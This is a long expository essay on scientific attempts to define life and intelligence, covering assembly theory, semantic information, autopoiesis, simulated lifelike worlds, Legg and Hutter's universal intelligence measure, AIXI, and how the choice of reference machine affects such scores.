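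Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Measurement of Assembly Indices are Required to Determine The Threshold*, reply that the theory predicts only that a threshold exists. The figure of 15 comes from measurements of organic molecules. The mineral clusters have different building blocks, so their indices aren't comparable with those of organic molecules. Nobody has measured these indices, and the clusters may be too unstable to measure. Walker and colleagues add that Hazen had previously assigned these minerals to an era in which life influenced mineral formation. Hazen and colleagues had partly anticipated this point, accepting that oxygen from photosynthesis may have helped to form ewingite but saying that ilmajokite forms without any biological influence.

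The reply is fair as a defence of the organic threshold. But Marshall and colleagues had also written that "all high MA molecules are produced by living (or technological) processes", where MA is the molecular assembly index, and that the method should work whatever elements alien life is made of. Hazen and colleagues were testing that broader claim, which the reply more or less gives up.

Siebert and colleagues now say that the threshold probably depends on the material, and that nobody has yet validated one for minerals or atmospheres. They also object that the repeating unit of a crystal can't be measured individually, but that objection doesn't rebut a calculation about clusters.

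### Is the index just compression?

The computer scientist Hector Zenil and his collaborators object instead that the assembly index is nothing new. ZIP compression replaces repeated passages in a file with references to earlier copies, so the compressed length indicates how repetitive the file was. Shannon entropy, an older measure, uses how often each symbol occurs in a message to calculate how unpredictable the symbols are.

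*Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon entropy and Rendered Redundant* (Ozelim, Uthamacumaran et al., 2024) claims to prove that the assembly index belongs to the same family as ZIP-style compression and is equivalent to Shannon entropy. It also reports a correlation of 0.874 between the index and the output of LZW, a standard compression algorithm. According to the paper, LZW separates organic from inorganic compounds in the same data at least as well as the index does, and the length of the molecules explains the success of both.

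Kempes and colleagues answer with counterexamples. The strings "zbzbzc" and "zzzbbc" contain the same letters, so they have the same entropy, but their indices are 4 and 5. When they shuffled a 16-letter string many times, the correlation between the index and LZW was only 0.25, which suggests that much of the higher figure comes from differences in length. They also prove that finding the index of a string is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every long string, whereas LZW is fast. Ozelim and colleagues reply that experiments at one fixed length don't test their claim, which is about what happens as strings get longer.

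*Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (Bieniawski, 2026) shows that the index of a string equals the size of its smallest grammar, the shortest set of two-part replacement rules that generates it. The index therefore measures compression, as the critics say, but it differs from the measure they named. A row of 64 zeros and the sequence 012 repeated nine times both have an index of 6, while a compressor from the ZIP family gives them 18 and 11. No formula could convert one measure into the other.

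Convergence in very long strings matters little for molecules with a few dozen bonds. A more serious, practical objection, which the mathematics doesn't address, is that the length of a molecule or an ordinary compressor may sort the samples just as well. If so, the 2021 result is weak evidence that the assembly index captures anything special about life. Kempes and colleagues respond that large molecules with repeating units can form without life and have a low index, so size alone would be an unreliable sign of life.

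Rutter and colleagues illustrate this with three molecules that have nearly the same score on an older complexity measure but assembly indices of 6, 15 and 25. They also report that using either of two older measures instead of the index would give false positive rates of 17 to 32 per cent, where a false positive is a molecule that scores above the older measure's threshold but not above the index's. All the molecules came from a database of natural products, so these rates can't show which measure is better at recognising life. A better test would compare molecules of the same size from living and lifeless sources.

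### Other planets' atmospheres

Astronomers can't put a distant planet's air in a mass spectrometer, but they can identify its gases from starlight. Most of these gases are far too simple to have an index near 15. The exoplanet white paper *Searching for Life-As-We-Don't-Know-It* (Walker, Janin and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a joint index for the whole atmosphere, which is the smallest number of joins needed to make all its detectable molecules when the molecules can share parts.

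Walker and colleagues compared the atmospheres of Solar System bodies and several model planets, and found Earth's the most complex. Venus's atmosphere has about as many kinds of bond as Earth's, but fewer kinds of molecule above a given abundance. They suggest that life may explain the difference. They don't yet have a threshold for how complex an atmosphere must be to indicate life, and their method could detect only a biosphere that had changed its planet's atmosphere. They also think there may be no sharp boundary between living and lifeless worlds.

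A joint index is a rather different measure from the one tested in 2021. It must be at least as large as the number of different molecules with more than one bond, so an atmosphere can score highly by containing many simple gases. The argument that chance can't make many copies of one very complicated molecule doesn't apply to it, so the white paper's statement that the approach "precludes false positive detections" seems premature. Oxygen gas, one of the best-known candidate signs of life, adds no joins, because the one bond between its two atoms is already a basic part.

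*Early Exploration of the Scientific Discovery Space for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2026), a collection of ideas for NASA's next flagship telescope, includes a proposal to test this idea by applying assembly theory to the spectra of about 30 planets less than twice as wide as Earth. Astronomers would need to detect the gases but not measure their amounts.

### A threshold from one planet

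The threshold depends mainly on lifeless samples, so it partly avoids the problem that all known life counts as a single example. Rocks, meteorites and flasks of chemicals don't descend from one ancestor, and researchers can test as many as they like.

Researchers have so far tested few kinds of lifeless sample. Marshall and colleagues name about nine. Even if those were random draws from all lifeless chemistry and none exceeded the threshold, up to 28 per cent of lifeless chemistry could still exceed it, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

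They weren't a random sample, either. Hazen and colleagues point out that organisms on Earth would probably have eaten any complex organic molecules that formed without life, so Earth is a poor place to look for false positives. Saturn's moon Titan, which is rich in organic compounds, might be better. The organic crystals that researchers expect there have estimated assembly indices of only 5 to 10, but Hazen and colleagues suspect that more complex ones exist in some places.

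Proponents can appeal to theory as well as samples. *Measuring Molecular Complexity* states the conjecture that a molecule becomes exponentially less likely to form without life with each extra step needed to build it. This is plausible if the parts join at random, but a lifeless process that strongly favoured certain joins could make complex molecules more often than the conjecture predicts. Kempes and colleagues say that nobody has found a lifeless environment that produces arbitrarily complex objects. This is true, but its weight as evidence depends on how hard people have looked.

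Having only one example of life is a bigger problem for the opposite inference, from a low index to the absence of life. Our evidence that living things tend to make molecules with an index above 15 comes only from Earth. Simpler organisms elsewhere, such as the cells without exact copying that Dyson imagined, might make nothing so complicated. This matters for anthropic arguments because we can't count living things with a method that misses an unknown share of them.

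### Living things and their products

Marshall and colleagues say they are looking for "what life does rather than attempting to define what life is". This description is right because the assembly index is a property of molecules, not organisms. A bottle of Taxol passes the test without being alive, and so can biological material 14 million years old.

Someone could turn the method into a definition by saying that life is any process that makes high-index objects in large numbers. Kempes and colleagues come close when they conjecture that life is the only mechanism that does so, for objects ranging from molecules to cells and memes. But this would define life as a process, without specifying where one living thing ends and another begins.

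A mule's tissues would presumably pass assembly theory's test as easily as a horse's, so sterility isn't the problem it is for NASA's definition. A dead mule would pass too, at least until its molecules broke down. A virus contains large proteins that should also pass, but a host cell made them, so the result doesn't settle whether the virus is alive or only a product of living cells.

The candle flame fails the test for life, as most people would want. It gives off carbon dioxide, water and soot, and the ring-shaped hydrocarbons in soot have repetitive structures, which keeps their assembly indices low. Rutter and colleagues calculate an index of 6 for one molecule of this type, benzo(j)fluoranthene, although it has 20 carbon atoms.

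A living ant passes the test, but so does a crushed one, and the assembly index is the same for one ant as for a nest. The index therefore doesn't count ants or provide evidence about whether they have experiences. At best, the method could identify places where life exists or has existed, and an anthropic argument would need another way to work out the number of observers there.

A chatbot is software, so it has no molecules of its own, and the theory has no tested threshold for the chips that run it. However, *Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy* (2024) classifies many pharmaceutical drugs as "technosignatures", because they are complex and wouldn't exist without human technology. A chatbot would be a technosignature for the same reason, so finding one on another planet would be excellent evidence of life there, whether or not the chatbot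 itself was alive.

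## Life defined by self-maintenance and information

Assembly theory applies only to molecules, so it can't be used directly to judge whether software is alive. Other definitions describe life by what a system does, without reference to chemistry, so in principle they apply equally to a cell, a robot or a program.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. His design has a constructor that builds whatever a coded description specifies, a copier that duplicates the description, and a controller that runs the two in turn. Given a description of the whole machine, the constructor builds a second machine and the copier supplies it with its own description. The machine uses the description first as instructions and then as data to copy, which is also how cells use DNA. Von Neumann worked out the design in detail on a cellular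 automaton, a grid of squares whose states change at each time step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Later copies inherit any error in the description, so the machines could evolve, but they don't feed or repair themselves.

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things by self-maintenance. They called a living thing an "autopoietic" system, a network of processes that makes its own parts, including the boundary that holds it together. A cell's enzymes help make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away. A mule counts as alive under this definition because autopoiesis doesn't require offspring, but a virus particle does not, because it makes nothing on its own. A candle flame keeps its own reaction going, but it is debatable whether the thin zone where it burns is a boundary it has made.

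Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Physics of Life* that living things differ from other self-sustaining systems because they use information about their surroundings to sustain themselves. A hurricane may sustain itself without such information.

### Measuring useful information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure this. They divide the world into a system and its environment, and start from the mutual information between them:

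I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here x is a state of the system, y is a state of the environment, and the sum runs over all pairs of states. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the state of one reduces your uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the two are independent.

Much of this information makes no difference to the system. Rain wets both a rock and the field around it, so each tells you something about the other, but the rock doesn't last any longer as a result. To isolate the useful part, Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a viability function, which measures how far the system still exists after a chosen time τ. They use negative entropy:

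V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is now the probability of each state at time τ. V is zero, its highest value, if the system is certain to be in one particular state, and it falls as the probability spreads over more states. They chose it because only a tiny share of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms are alive. By one estimate, the arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to 1. A system that could be in almost any state is therefore almost certainly dead.

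The procedure is a thought experiment or a simulation:

1. Run the system and its environment for time τ and calculate the viability.
2. Go back to the start and pair each system with an environment drawn at random, which replaces p(x, y) with p(x) p(y) and destroys the mutual information.
3. Run them again under the same laws. The fall in viability is the value of the information.
4. Try partial scrambling, which hides only some differences between environments from the system. Find the version that removes the most information without changing the viability. The mutual information that remains is the semantic information.

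Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare a rock, a hurricane and a bird that has hidden food in a forest. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster over a year. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean are much the same an hour later. But a bird moved to an unfamiliar forest can't find its food and is more likely to die within the year, so the bird has semantic information and the other two have little or none.

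Information can also do harm. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would do better with its information scrambled. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give that information a negative value but still count it as semantic, because it affects whether the bacterium persists.

They suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient. Many nonliving things have some semantic information. A printed railway timetable, for example, lasts partly because it matches its surroundings. If someone swapped the timetables between stations, staff would soon throw them away.

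### A forager and its food

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, food is equally likely to be at any of five places in a row. A forager starts at place 3 knowing exactly where the food is. It moves towards the food, eats once it is at most one place away, and dies if it goes too long without eating.

The forager starts with log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. If we scramble all of it, the forager heads for a random place. It still eats immediately if the food is at place 2, 3 or 4, which happens 60 per cent of the time. If the food is at place 1, the forager finds it only by heading for place 1 or 2, which it does with a chance of 2 in 5. The chance is the same if the food is at place 5. Overall, the forager eats 76 per cent of the time (60 + 40 × 2/5) and otherwise starves.

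Now suppose we scramble only the differences between places 2, 3 and 4. The forager still knows whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle, and it never starves. These cases have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the remaining information is

2 × 1/5 × log₂ 5 + 3/5 × log₂ (5/3) = 1.37 bits.

Any further scrambling would make some foragers starve, so 1.37 of the original 2.32 bits are semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate that the information raises viability by 22.1 bits, but that figure depends heavily on how many states they assigned to a dead forager.

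Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a more realistic forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. The forager burns fuel as it crosses a plain where food appears and decays at random. In the main simulations, it detects food up to 4 units away, turns towards it, and collects anything within 1 unit. The researchers measured viability by expected lifetime instead of negative entropy.

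They scrambled the information by adding an error to the direction the forager turned. The error could be up to 180η degrees either way, where η runs from 0 for a perfect sensor to 1 for a useless one. Each detection then supplies log₂(1/η) bits. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

The foragers' lifetimes hardly changed until the information fell below a threshold, and then dropped sharply. The threshold comes from geometry. A forager that can reach 1 unit to either side will always catch food 4 units away if its error is below arcsin(1/4), or about 14.5 degrees. This corresponds to an η of about 0.08, or 3.6 bits per detection. With reach r and detection range R, the threshold is log₂[π / arcsin(r/R)]. It doesn't depend on the forager's speed or metabolism, and it held for four search strategies.

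Lifetimes fall slightly even above the threshold, because a forager that aims a little wrong takes longer to reach its food. By Sowinski and colleagues' formula, this shortens its lifetime by at most about 4 per cent at the threshold. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows no loss. By that standard, every extra bit of precision would be semantic, and a perfect sensor supplies infinitely many bits. The figure of 3.6 bits therefore depends on a judgement about how large a loss can be ignored.

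The forager's semantic information also depends on how much food there is. With the main settings, a forager with half a tank of fuel and a useless sensor lives on average for five-sixths as long as a full tank would last, because it finds some food by luck. If food were plentiful enough, it would live almost indefinitely without a working sensor. It would then have almost no semantic information, even though its body and sensor were the same. A tapeworm surrounded by digested food may likewise need very little semantic information, and few people would call it less alive because of that.

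### Flames, programs and the scientist's choices

Sowinski and colleagues say that viability comes from the system itself, unlike a goal that an outsider assigns. Kolchinsky and Wolpert are more cautious and say that the scientist chooses the viability function. The scientist also chooses where the system ends, how long to wait, and which starting conditions to consider. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't discuss candle flames or chatbots, but depending on these choices, their procedure can count either one as alive or not alive.

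Suppose many flames burn on identical candles, one on each table. If we swap the flames around, they burn as before, so they have no semantic information. Now suppose each table has two candlesticks and only one of them, chosen at random, holds a candle. The position of the flame then carries 1 bit of information about the position of the candle. Scrambling the flames' positions puts half of them over an empty candlestick, where they go out, so this bit is semantic.

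The bit disappears again if we wait a day, because the candle burns out in either case. It also disappears if we draw the boundary around both the flame and its candle, since the correlation is then inside the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure counts only information the system acquires over time. It would exclude the flame on the candlestick, but probably not a forest fire, which spreads to wherever there is fuel.

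A chatbot's program stays in memory for the next second whatever its users want, so its information about them isn't semantic over a second. It may be semantic over a year, because the owner might delete a chatbot that gave unsuitable answers. The result also depends on how we measure persistence, or viability. Wiping the memory to zeros gives the highest possible viability if we use negative entropy, because it leaves the memory in one perfectly ordered state, but zero viability if we use the probability that the program can still run.

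Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making some of these choices more objective by picking the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that give the most semantic information. But for a flame, that would favour arrangements like the two candlesticks, so flames would have some semantic information after all.

*On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (Koh and Ling, 2013) uses a checklist instead. A living system must have a boundary, a program that can change, an energy supply, and the ability to adapt and to regenerate. Incomplete systems also count if they can take over a host, as a virus does. Koh and Ling conclude that computer viruses are alive, with the beginning and end of the code as the boundary and electricity as the energy supply, but that a stored text file isn't. Their verdict also depends on where they draw the boundary, because some computer viruses can't start themselves, and to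 include these they treat the whole infected computer as the organism.

### Looking for life in simulated worlds

If a definition of life doesn't depend on chemistry, researchers can test it in simulated worlds, where they can see everything that happens. Martinez-Saito (2025), in *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter*, searched 41 such worlds for things both complex and long-lasting. Each world was a box of 256 particles of four kinds, which attracted or repelled one another with randomly chosen strengths. The forces didn't have to be mutual, so one kind of particle could be attracted to another kind that it repelled.

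The search program groups nearby particles into clusters, and clusters into larger clusters. It is "lazy" because at each step it tests only one randomly chosen merger and one split at each level. It makes a change if the new grouping fits the particles better. Martinez-Saito then gives each entity a "lifeness" score equal to the amount of information needed to describe its structure multiplied by how long it lasts.

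Among worlds with fairly long-range forces, those with the longest range had the highest lifeness in their largest clusters. Worlds with shorter-range forces showed no such pattern. But some nearly frozen worlds also scored highly, because a stiff lattice of particles is complicated and lasts a long time. Martinez-Saito, who explains that the program ignores motion, left three of these worlds out of the statistical analysis. Leaving them out is sensible, but it relies on the intuitive sense of what looks alive that the score was meant to replace. Martinez-Saito's own impression was the only direct check that high scores go with a lifelike appearance.

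Multiplying complexity by lifespan also lets a long life make up for a simple structure. A stone that lasts a billion years would outscore an ant that lives for one year, unless the ant were at least a billion times as complex. The program also treats an entity as new whenever its membership changes, so a growing animal would count as a series of short-lived entities.

Kee and McCrum (2026), in *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature*, compared whole worlds instead of looking for entities within them. The worlds were cellular automata, grids of squares that are either live or dead and change according to how many of their eight neighbours are live. In the best known, Conway's Game of Life, a live square survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead square comes to life if it has exactly three. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid.

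There are 2^18, or 262,144, possible sets of rules of this type. Kee and McCrum compared the Game of Life with 1,000 others, using ten random starting boards for each set of rules and measuring how long each board took to empty or begin repeating. The Game of Life lasted far longer than any other. They attribute this to a trait they call temporal retention of information, and propose that living systems share it. A system with this trait preserves something of its past but also keeps changing. A board that never changes lacks the trait, even though it preserves its past perfectly.

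It is surprising that none of the 1,000 lasted longer. Under some rules, such as Seeds, a random start on a large board turns into a chaotic pattern that wouldn't repeat until long after any simulation had ended. A sample of 1,000 would probably include rules like these. If so, long-lasting change alone can't distinguish a lifelike world from a noisy one.

Kee and McCrum's argument is also weak because it is another inference from a single example. They chose the Game of Life because they already considered it lifelike, found its most unusual feature, and proposed that feature as a sign of life. Because they rank sets of rules, their result doesn't identify anything on the board that we could count as an observer.

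### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

Autopoiesis, like Koh and Ling's checklist, is meant to give a yes-or-no answer, while semantic information and lifeness give a number. Martinez-Saito defends treating life as a matter of degree by comparing life to a phase of matter. Water and steam are easy to tell apart in bulk, but a single molecule is neither liquid nor gas. Similarly, a live horse is easy to tell from a dead one, but the distinction blurs at the scale of viruses. Kee and McCrum also prefer a spectrum, which they call "livingness".

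Life could have borderline cases without coming in degrees. If life is a yes-or-no property with a vague boundary, a horse and a bacterium are both alive, and only cases such as viruses are unclear. If life comes in degrees, the horse may be more alive than the bacterium, even though neither is a borderline case. The two ideas are easy to confuse. Koh and Ling offer a yes-or-no definition but also describe a computer virus on a server as "much more alive" than a text file.

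We can always turn a degree into a yes-or-no property by choosing a cut-off, but these measures don't supply one. The threshold of 3.6 bits separates the information that one forager needs from the information it could do without, so it isn't a cut-off for whether the forager is alive.

The numbers are also hard to interpret as amounts of life. Sowinski and colleagues' forager needs 3.6 bits at each detection, while Kolchinsky and Wolpert's needs 1.37 bits in total, but it would be absurd to call the first more than twice as alive. An argument that weighted observers by how alive they are would work only if these ratios were meaningful. The measures can even rank things differently, since a rock has almost no semantic information but may have a very high lifeness.

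## Universal intelligence: Legg and Hutter's formula

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure concerns a single goal, staying in existence, whereas the best-known formula for intelligence covers every goal for which a computer could calculate a score. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed this formula, starting from what existing definitions of intelligence have in common.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. One is "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and another is skill at achieving whatever you want in life. Most of the ten describe an individual trying to succeed in surroundings they don't fully know. Legg and Hutter condense this into their own definition, on which intelligence is how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments.

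Legg and Hutter grouped these ten definitions for their similar views, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. But they also discuss definitions that stress reasoning, learning or knowledge, and argue that all three matter because they help people achieve goals.

### Building the formula

An agent, written π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after the agent acts. Rewards are numbers between 0 and 1, and they let a tester set a goal without language, much as a trainer teaches a dog with treats. For example, a chess environment could give a reward only for a win.

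An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward on the first turn, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The total depends on how many turns you count. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 a turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 a turn and then earns 1.0. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it trails by about 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by admitting only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. How much speed matters then depends on how each environment spreads its rewards over time.

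Legg and Hutter include every such environment that a computer could simulate, with chance events allowed. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

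To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program and U is the reference machine, a computer that can run any program. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

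Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments. (U accepts no program that is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) A simple environment isn't necessarily an easy one. An enormously complicated environment would be easy if it paid the full reward whatever the agent did.

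### A person and a thermostat

Suppose there are only three environments, each a game. In each game, a room is cold on half the turns, at random, and the agent presses On or Off. The On game rewards pressing On. The alternation game rewards pressing a different button from last time. The heating game rewards pressing On when the room is cold and Off when it is warm. An agent that follows a game's rule from the start earns a total reward of 1 in that game.

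A thermostat earns 1 in the heating game and an average of 0.5 in each of the others. A person has to work out the rules and loses some reward while doing so.

| Game | Complexity | Weight | Person earns | Thermostat earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternation | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Heating | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The person scores 0.9/2 + 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 = 0.725, and the thermostat scores 0.5/2 + 0.5/4 + 1/8 = 0.5. The person scores higher because they are fairly good at all three games, while the thermostat is perfect at only one. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. They rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards before.

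Nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about more complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. They say people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

### AIXI, and why nobody can build it

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter introduced it in 2000, and the formula for intelligence grew out of it. On each turn, AIXI would:

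1. consider every computable environment, giving each a starting weight of 2^(−K);
2. use Bayes' rule to adjust the weights to fit everything that has happened so far;
3. calculate the total future reward it could expect after each possible action, averaged over the environments; and
4. take the action with the highest expected total.

AIXI has the highest weighted average reward across environments, but not the highest reward in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent that started with a lot of knowledge about Earth would do better here than AIXI.

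No program can calculate AIXI's actions exactly, because no program can calculate K for every string. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a string, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which. The score Υ cannot be calculated exactly either, because it also uses the weights 2^(−K).

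Legg and Hutter accept that nobody can fully test for intelligence as they define it, and compare it with randomness, which has the same limitation. Statisticians check a sequence for many kinds of pattern, and accept that they may have missed one. Researchers can likewise approximate AIXI. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes the existing algorithms for doing so as impractical. Brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computing power to become steadily more intelligent.

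### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a different reference machine could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. In the toy example, a small change to the machine is enough. The new machine reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, it runs the heating game, and if the bit is 1, it passes the rest of the program to the original machine.

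The heating game now has a complexity of 1, the On game 2 and the alternation game 3. The person's score falls to 0.6/2 + 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.625, while the thermostat's rises to 1/2 + 0.5/4 + 0.5/8 = 0.6875. The thermostat now scores higher than the person, although neither behaves any differently and no game's complexity changed by more than 2 bits.

Mathematicians often ignore the choice of machine because of the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so the complexities the two machines give for a string differ by at most a constant, however long the string is. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the programming languages Lisp and Python as an example. The constant hardly matters when we compare very long strings. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the complexity is an exponent, so a 1,000-bit interpreter could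 change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They discount later rewards and use a slightly wider class of environments than the 2007 paper. They prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, and any ε above zero, there is a reference machine on which the agent scores within ε of the maximum. They also prove that for any version of AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores at most ε, while some other agent scores at least 1 − ε on that machine.

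To give the thermostat a high intelligence score, for example, we could use their construction of an environment with a trap. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent does exactly what a thermostat would do, but gives no reward after the first departure. We then choose a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. A person who departed even once, out of curiosity, would get almost no reward from then on, while the thermostat would score about as well as any agent could.

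The machine needn't be very elaborate. If ordinary environments keep about a thousandth of the weight, the original machine's programs become only about 10 bits longer on the new one. So we can't exclude such machines just by requiring short interpreters. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that any such rule needs a standard machine to measure the interpreters against, and someone has to choose that machine too.

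The problem is much less serious for prediction. A system that only predicts a sequence sees the next term whether or not it guessed correctly, so it can recover from a bad starting point after a limited number of mistakes. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a similar guarantee for trained predictors, in which changing the machine affects only the constants. An agent, however, learns only about the actions it takes. If AIXI initially assigns a very high probability to a button causing permanent ruin, it may never press the button and so never learn whether it does.

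*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that forcing AIXI to explore can help with this. Exploration improves the agent but doesn't improve the measure, because the score of the person or the thermostat would still depend on how the machine weights the environments.

Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, and their proof doesn't show that Lisp and Python would disagree about any pair of real agents. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find one based on how easily universal machines simulate each other. His calculation would have given each machine a stable probability, but no such set of probabilities exists.

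### Occam's razor and the choice of tasks

Even with an agreed machine, someone could ask why simple environments should count for more. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, like judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. Scientists find both simplicity and complexity, in particles and galaxies or in cells and mammals.

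The complaint about vagueness isn't quite fair to Legg and Hutter. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a machine, although the choice of machine is still vague. The other complaint is harder to answer. The weights must add up to a finite total, so all but a finite number of environments must have tiny weights. This forces some preference for short programs in the long run, but the weight doesn't have to halve with each extra bit, and the On game doesn't have to count for more than the heating game.

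Legg and Hutter could reply that they are defining intelligence, not describing the universe. They imagine a game in which answering "Yes" has earned you $10 twelve times in a row, but a thirteenth "Yes" will get you shot. The intelligent answer is still "Yes", though a less intelligent player who missed the pattern may survive by luck. If intelligence means acting sensibly on the evidence, a preference for simple explanations could be part of it even in a world where that preference sometimes leads to bad outcomes. Dominitz and Manski's objection is stronger against anyone who uses the score to predict an agent's real-world performance.

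*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the broader point that whether an agent has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most things a person can, depends on the probability distribution over tasks. Majumdar defines generality by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness, all relative to a stated distribution. The proof considers an agent that does well at one task and badly at another. The agent can meet the conditions if the first task is certain to come up, but fails them if the second is.

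A small change in the probabilities of tasks can disqualify an agent. If the definition allows an agent to fail at 5 per cent of tasks, shifting slightly more than 5 per cent of the probability onto a task it can't do will always disqualify it. The proof requires the shift to exceed the permitted failure rate, although Majumdar describes the necessary shift as arbitrarily small.

We could try to avoid choosing a distribution by judging each agent under the worst one possible. Majumdar shows that an agent's score would then be its score on its worst task, which in the toy example is 0.6 for the person and 0.5 for the thermostat. But with Legg and Hutter's full set of environments, every agent would score zero, because the set includes one that never gives any reward.

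Majumdar's argument is consistent with Legg and Hutter's formula, which already contains a distribution over environments, the weights 2^(−K). Critics had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, and Legg and Hutter replied that their weights are unequal. Majumdar's argument does mean, however, that "universal" describes the range of environments and not the weights, which remain a choice.

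### Attempts at repair

Genewein and colleagues now say that they use the score to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AIXI at the far end, and not as a literal measure. They accept that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours, and suggest giving more weight to tasks of "current and future human interest". They also concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. Their possible remedy is to train a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, though someone would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

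We could also choose the reference machine by agreement. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point" machine, an obvious choice that everyone could converge on. That would make scores comparable, just as agreeing on the metre made lengths comparable. But agreeing on a machine gives us no reason to think that the agents with the highest scores are really the most intelligent.

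Averaging over all machines doesn't remove the choice either, because the average needs a weight for each machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a weighted mix of all the universal machines gives the same class of starting assumptions as using one machine at a time.

A repair that changes the reference machine has produced a working test. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model as the machine and short English descriptions as the programs. The test asks for the next terms in a sequence. For example, H, H, L, B, B, C continues with N, O, F, because the terms are the first letters of the chemical symbols in order. The difficulty of a sequence is the fewest bits needed to encode a hint that enables the reference model to continue it, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes. An improbable hint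 takes more bits to encode than a predictable one.

Counting processing time makes the measure computable in principle, because a program that runs forever can't have the lowest value. In practice, another language model proposes the hints and may miss one that gives a lower value. The method also rejects any sequence for which a rival pattern with a similar value gives a different continuation.

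Hernández-Orallo gave 12 language models the 51 sequences that passed every check when Qwen3-14B, a small open model, was the reference machine. The harder the sequence by this measure, the fewer models solved it, with a correlation of −0.79. Much of that correlation may come from how improbable the visible terms are under the reference model, since using that improbability alone as the measure of difficulty gives −0.68.

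The choice of reference machine still affects the ranking. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5's fitted accuracy drops to one-third at a difficulty of 105 bits, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 94. With Phi-4, another small model, the figures are 97 and 125, so the order reverses. Part of the change may be due to the sequences, since a different set passed the checks with Phi-4. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first with both references.

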